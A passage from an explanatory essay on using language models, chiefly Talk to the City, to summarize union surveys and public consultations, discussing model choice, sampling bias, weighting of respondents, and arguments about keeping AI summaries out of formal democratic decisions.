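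The case for proprietary models is that they are cheap, good and easy to use. An organizer pays a few dollars per report and needs no special hardware. In the DeliberationBank study, GPT-5 Mini scored highest, at 0.622. The best open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B at 0.609. It scored about a tenth of a point lower than GPT-5 Mini on the five-point scale, but higher than Google's and xAI's proprietary models.

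The gap can be wider when a model has to sort arguments. Najera and colleagues found that the open-weight Llama 3.3 did about as well as the proprietary models on support and opposition. When using the experts' categories, it matched the researchers on 55% of the sample, compared with 70% for Gemini and 63% for GPT-5.4. It still did better than Mistral Medium, which is also proprietary. Today's best open-weight models are far more capable than the GPT-4 models used for the reports from Taiwan and Michigan.

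An organizer can keep the same version of an open-weight model for years, let outsiders repeat the analysis, and process the responses on its own machines. A large model may require rented servers, which would put the responses back on another company's computers, but a small one avoids this. Tang ran a facilitation prompt on Zephyr, an open-weight model that works on very modest machines. The small model in the French study added far less of its own analysis than GPT-4.1 did, but the researchers first had to train it on corrected examples, which few unions could do.

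It is unclear whether the current version of Talk to the City supports open-weight models. The AI Objectives Institute's 2024 specification sheet names only GPT-4 and Claude, both proprietary. To keep the responses in-house, developers would have to replace both the model and the Google Firebase and cloud storage that the institute tells them to set up.

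## Who is consulted, and what a report can be used for

Even a perfect summary describes only the people who answered. If the warehouse union sends out its question by email and few night-shift workers read it, the report will mostly describe the day shift's views, whichever model the union uses. One of the tool's assumptions, according to the AI Objectives Institute's specification sheet, is that organizers "can reliably survey sufficiently representative samples of their populations".

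The software doesn't check whether they have. In GainForest's copy of the AI Objectives Institute's code, each row must have an identifier and a comment, and can also include a participant's name and details of a video, but it has no standard field for age, region or shift. Organizers who use a Google Sheet can limit each email address to one submission. This prevents repeat submissions from the same address, but it doesn't show whether a respondent belongs to the union or who didn't reply.

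Collecting more responses doesn't necessarily make them more representative. A larger random sample has a smaller margin of error, but if the same kinds of people keep volunteering, 10,000 responses can be as lopsided as 100.

### Who took part in the three deployments

More than 400 people attended the Taiwanese workshops, which covered the development of language models, medical data, data sharing, blockchain technology and education. Experts helped set the questions, and participants received reading material beforehand. The resulting report could show what people raised after learning about a subject and discussing it, but not how common those opinions were in Taiwan. People who give up their time for a workshop on AI are unlikely to be typical of the population. Turan and McKenzie credit the tool with "clear, unbiased representations of public sentiment", but they give no breakdown of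 the participants by age, occupation or region.

Taiwan has also chosen participants in other ways. In a 2024 transcript on archive.tw, an official from the digital ministry describes a separate deliberation that March as "statistically representative of the entire Taiwan". For assemblies in Taipei and Tainan, Tang says the organizers spent a month collecting opinions online, then invited "the people who raise very good points" to meet for a day. That is a sensible way to find ideas, but it favors articulate people, so the number of participants who support an idea is weak evidence of how much support it has in the city.

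The twelve people interviewed in Michigan came from the community around Silent Cry, an advocacy group. Many of those who had been in prison had served more than ten years. Their stories can prove that a problem exists and show a lawmaker how it works, as the account of the abandoned house does. But they can't show what share of former prisoners in Michigan struggle to find housing, and people in touch with an advocacy group may differ from those who aren't.

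Heal Michigan didn't need a random sample, because its purpose was to help a community make its case. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes approaches to democracy that rely on choosing individuals by lot. It argues that these approaches are based on an idea of disinterested people exchanging reasons, and leave out much of how real publics work. A union or a campaign has its own interests, and a report can legitimately present them as long as readers know whose they are.

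At the Mina Foundation, fewer than half of the members responded, and many of those voted without giving a reason. The votes could show what respondents preferred, but the report could explain only the choices of those who wrote something. If opponents of a proposal write more than its supporters, the report can be full of objections even when the proposal is popular. Members' influence also depends on how many of the project's digital tokens they own, and a count of respondents wouldn't show whether the members who hold most of the tokens disagree with the majority of people.

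Turan and McKenzie blame the sparse report on weak incentives to write long answers, and suggest that a chatbot could get people to say more by asking follow-up questions. This might help with members who voted but gave no reason, but it would do less for those who never responded.

### Counting claims and counting people

Even among respondents, some people take up more of the report than others. If the Michigan interviewees had contributed equally, each would have accounted for 8% of the claims, but the actual shares ranged from 6% to 15%. The report ranks topics by number of claims, so a topic that one person raises ten times can rank above a topic that nine people each raise once.

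The ranking also depends on how the model merges claims. In the fictional union report, "Physical environment" would have tied with "Scheduling" if the model had kept Ana's and Ben's complaints about air separate, even though three workers talked about schedules and two about air.

The designers can reply that reports give the number of respondents too. This answers much of the objection, as long as readers look at that number and the organizer has kept track of who said what. The Taiwanese organizers anonymized more than 2,000 opinions, about five per participant on average. If they removed the names without replacing them with codes, nobody could tell whether ten similar opinions came from ten people or two.

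The order of the topics still matters, since many readers will start at the top. *Finding cruxes in T3C* (Talk to the City), the designers' write-up of a prototype that looks for disagreements, describes another way to order a report. For each subtopic, the model writes a statement meant to split the speakers as evenly as possible and predicts who would agree with it. Users can then sort the statements by how many different people expressed an opinion, instead of by how many claims the subtopic contains.

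Counting people works only if the model attributes opinions correctly. When the designers tried the prototype on essays about AI, it recorded the researcher Katja Grace as believing that work on making AI more capable is crucial for learning how to make it safe. The quote was exact, but it came from a list of other people's opinions that Grace was discussing, so a count of speakers would have wrongly included her among those who hold that view.

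Neither count measures how much people care. Counting each person once per topic gives a passing remark the same weight as an hour of testimony, and someone who doesn't mention air quality when answering an open question may still think it matters.

### What weighting could repair

Pollsters often correct for uneven participation by giving more weight to respondents from groups underrepresented in the sample. The University of Michigan's *Detroiters cautious about government use of AI, U-M survey finds* describes a 2025 survey of more than 2,100 residents. The researchers weighted the results to match the city's demographics.

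A union could do the same with the counts in its report. Suppose it has 1,000 members and 100 of them respond:

| Shift | Members | Respondents | Respondents who mention air quality | Weight per respondent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 700 | 90 | 9 | 0.78 |
| Night | 300 | 10 | 8 | 3.00 |

Each weight is the group's share of the membership divided by its share of the respondents. For the night shift, this is 30% divided by 10%, or 3. Weighting raises the share of respondents who mention air quality from 17% to 31%, because the night shift counts for 30% of the result instead of 10%.

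To do this, the union would need each respondent's shift, the number of members who work each shift, and an identifier connecting every claim to a person. Talk to the City's standard data format has a place for the identifier but not for the shift, so the union would have to store the shifts elsewhere and calculate the weights itself. Recording the shift also makes people easier to identify, particularly on a small night crew.

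Weighting has limits even with good data. Ten people represent 300, so if one of them hadn't mentioned air quality, the result would have fallen by three percentage points. Weighting also assumes that the night workers who answered resemble those who didn't. If the most exhausted workers never saw the question, giving their colleagues more weight won't recover their views. Nor can weighting add a claim that nobody made, though it can change the order of the topics.

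### The argument for keeping summaries out of formal decisions

Suppose the union gets its sample right. Its leaders could publish the report to start a discussion, or they could take its top three topics straight into contract talks. The second use is close to what Lazar and Manuali (2024) warn against in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*. They want to keep language models "well clear" of formal democratic decisions, but are more hopeful about the informal public sphere, where people look for information, organize and hold their leaders to account. They kept this conclusion in the version published in *Minds and Machines* in 2026.

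They take the case for summaries seriously. An inclusive consultation produces a huge amount of text that takes a lot of work to analyze. Civil servants' analysis is plausibly "lossy and biased" too, since people can't reliably process that much information. Language models generally summarize well, so using them might make governments more responsive.

Summarizing involves choosing which views to include and grouping similar ones. Lazar and Manuali write that, in the extreme case, a summary is a decision procedure, because it turns many different inputs into a single output. Their wider argument gives two reasons to be wary of using a model for such a procedure.

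One criticism is that some parts of the democratic process are valuable apart from the results they produce and shouldn't be automated. Being heard could be one of them. If the union's members are entitled to a hearing from their leaders, a model that reads the responses for them doesn't provide it, even if its summary is excellent.

The other is that people with unequal power and deep moral disagreements need fair and transparent procedures to settle their disputes. In a ballot, everyone knows the rule in advance, and the losing side can ask for a recount. If a demand misses the top three in a Talk to the City report, its supporters can't easily tell whether too few colleagues shared it or whether the model split it between two topics.

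This second reason is strongest when a summary replaces a vote, and weaker when the alternative is an overworked official who reads some of the responses. That official also selects and groups opinions, usually without publishing the rules or linking each conclusion to a quote.

Lazar and Manuali mention Talk to the City only once, in describing Recursive Public, a project that built on Taiwan's system for consulting citizens online. Participants used Polis to submit and vote on statements about AI. A language model summarized and grouped the arguments, and Talk to the City placed similar ones near each other on a map. The project produced a list of priorities, then repeated the process on one of them to write policy guidelines. Lazar and Manuali present this as a more creative use of summarization than condensing submissions to a government consultation. They describe only the early version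 of Talk to the City, which mapped opinions, and don't assess the later reports or their error rates.

### What the designers say the tool is for

The designers don't propose to replace voting. Turan and McKenzie want AI to "augment rather than automate" policymaking, and the AI Objectives Institute says that automated analysis can't replace human discussions. It lists secure voting with identity checks as outside the tool's scope. It does expect the tool to help leaders understand an issue well enough to ask more specific questions afterwards.

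The institute also wants readers to trust reports as "accurate but not precise" representations of what a population believes, to allow for the model's errors. This would be reasonable if the errors were random, because they would average out. But a report on a union is skewed in a consistent direction if it is based mainly on responses from the day shift, as is a report that tends to leave out unusual opinions. Such reports are inaccurate, and readers can't correct for that by treating the numbers as approximate.

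### The case for deliberation at scale

*Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) makes a more ambitious case for AI. It points out that existing methods involve either a few people in depth or many people superficially. Citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members. Anyone can comment on a proposed regulation, but commenters rarely engage with each other. Town halls favor people with time and confidence, and tend to exclude shift workers and people who aren't fluent in the language.

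Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI can do three things for many more people at little extra cost: ask participants questions that make them reflect on their views, summarize and group thousands of contributions, and help keep the discussion civil. Translation and simpler language could also allow people excluded by the usual formats to take part.

These savings don't cover every cost of a good assembly. Enríquez and colleagues list careful sampling among the costs of traditional deliberation, along with facilitators, venues and payments to participants. A language model makes it cheaper to read responses from 10,000 people, but somebody still has to reach the people who wouldn't otherwise respond.

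Much of their evidence also concerns deliberation, in which people hear each other's reasons and may change their minds. They cite studies in which participants learned more about policy and became less hostile to political opponents. A union survey followed by a Talk to the City report wouldn't necessarily have those effects, because the members might never talk to each other. The AI Objectives Institute lists the lack of such feedback among the tool's intentional limitations. In Taiwan, participants deliberated in the workshops, before the tool processed anything.

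Enríquez and colleagues say that parts of AI-assisted deliberation can work in carefully designed settings, but acknowledge that nobody has yet shown it working reliably across deployments. They recommend that people validate what the AI writes and that participants have a way to flag misrepresentation.

### Where the sides disagree

Enríquez and colleagues explicitly adopt Lazar and Manuali's division between formal decisions and informal debate, and the designers also oppose replacing human judgment. The harder question is how close a summary can come to a decision before it becomes part of it.

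Turan and McKenzie are comfortable with Talk to the City coming quite close to decision-making. They say it has been part of large policy consultations in Taiwan, including one on same-sex marriage. In the Mina Foundation's planned process, members' votes decide whether a proposal passes, and Talk to the City displays the votes and the reasons behind them. If the votes are mixed, a committee revises the proposal and members vote again. The tool's account of the objections could therefore affect what the committee changes. Lazar and Manuali would see that as a reason for caution, while the designers want the tool to help the committee understand the objections.

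Public consultations are similarly hard to classify because they are often an official step in making policy, but the responses don't bind the government. Someone would have to watch how officials use the summaries, and Weinberg argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern this kind of technology.

A later vote doesn't remove the summary's influence either. Suppose the union's leaders use the report to write a ballot, and members choose between earlier schedules and better ventilation. If the model missed Dana's point about swaps, nobody can vote for it, even if the count is fair. The leaders could publish the draft ballot first and let members add options, which would give Dana a chance to add swaps.
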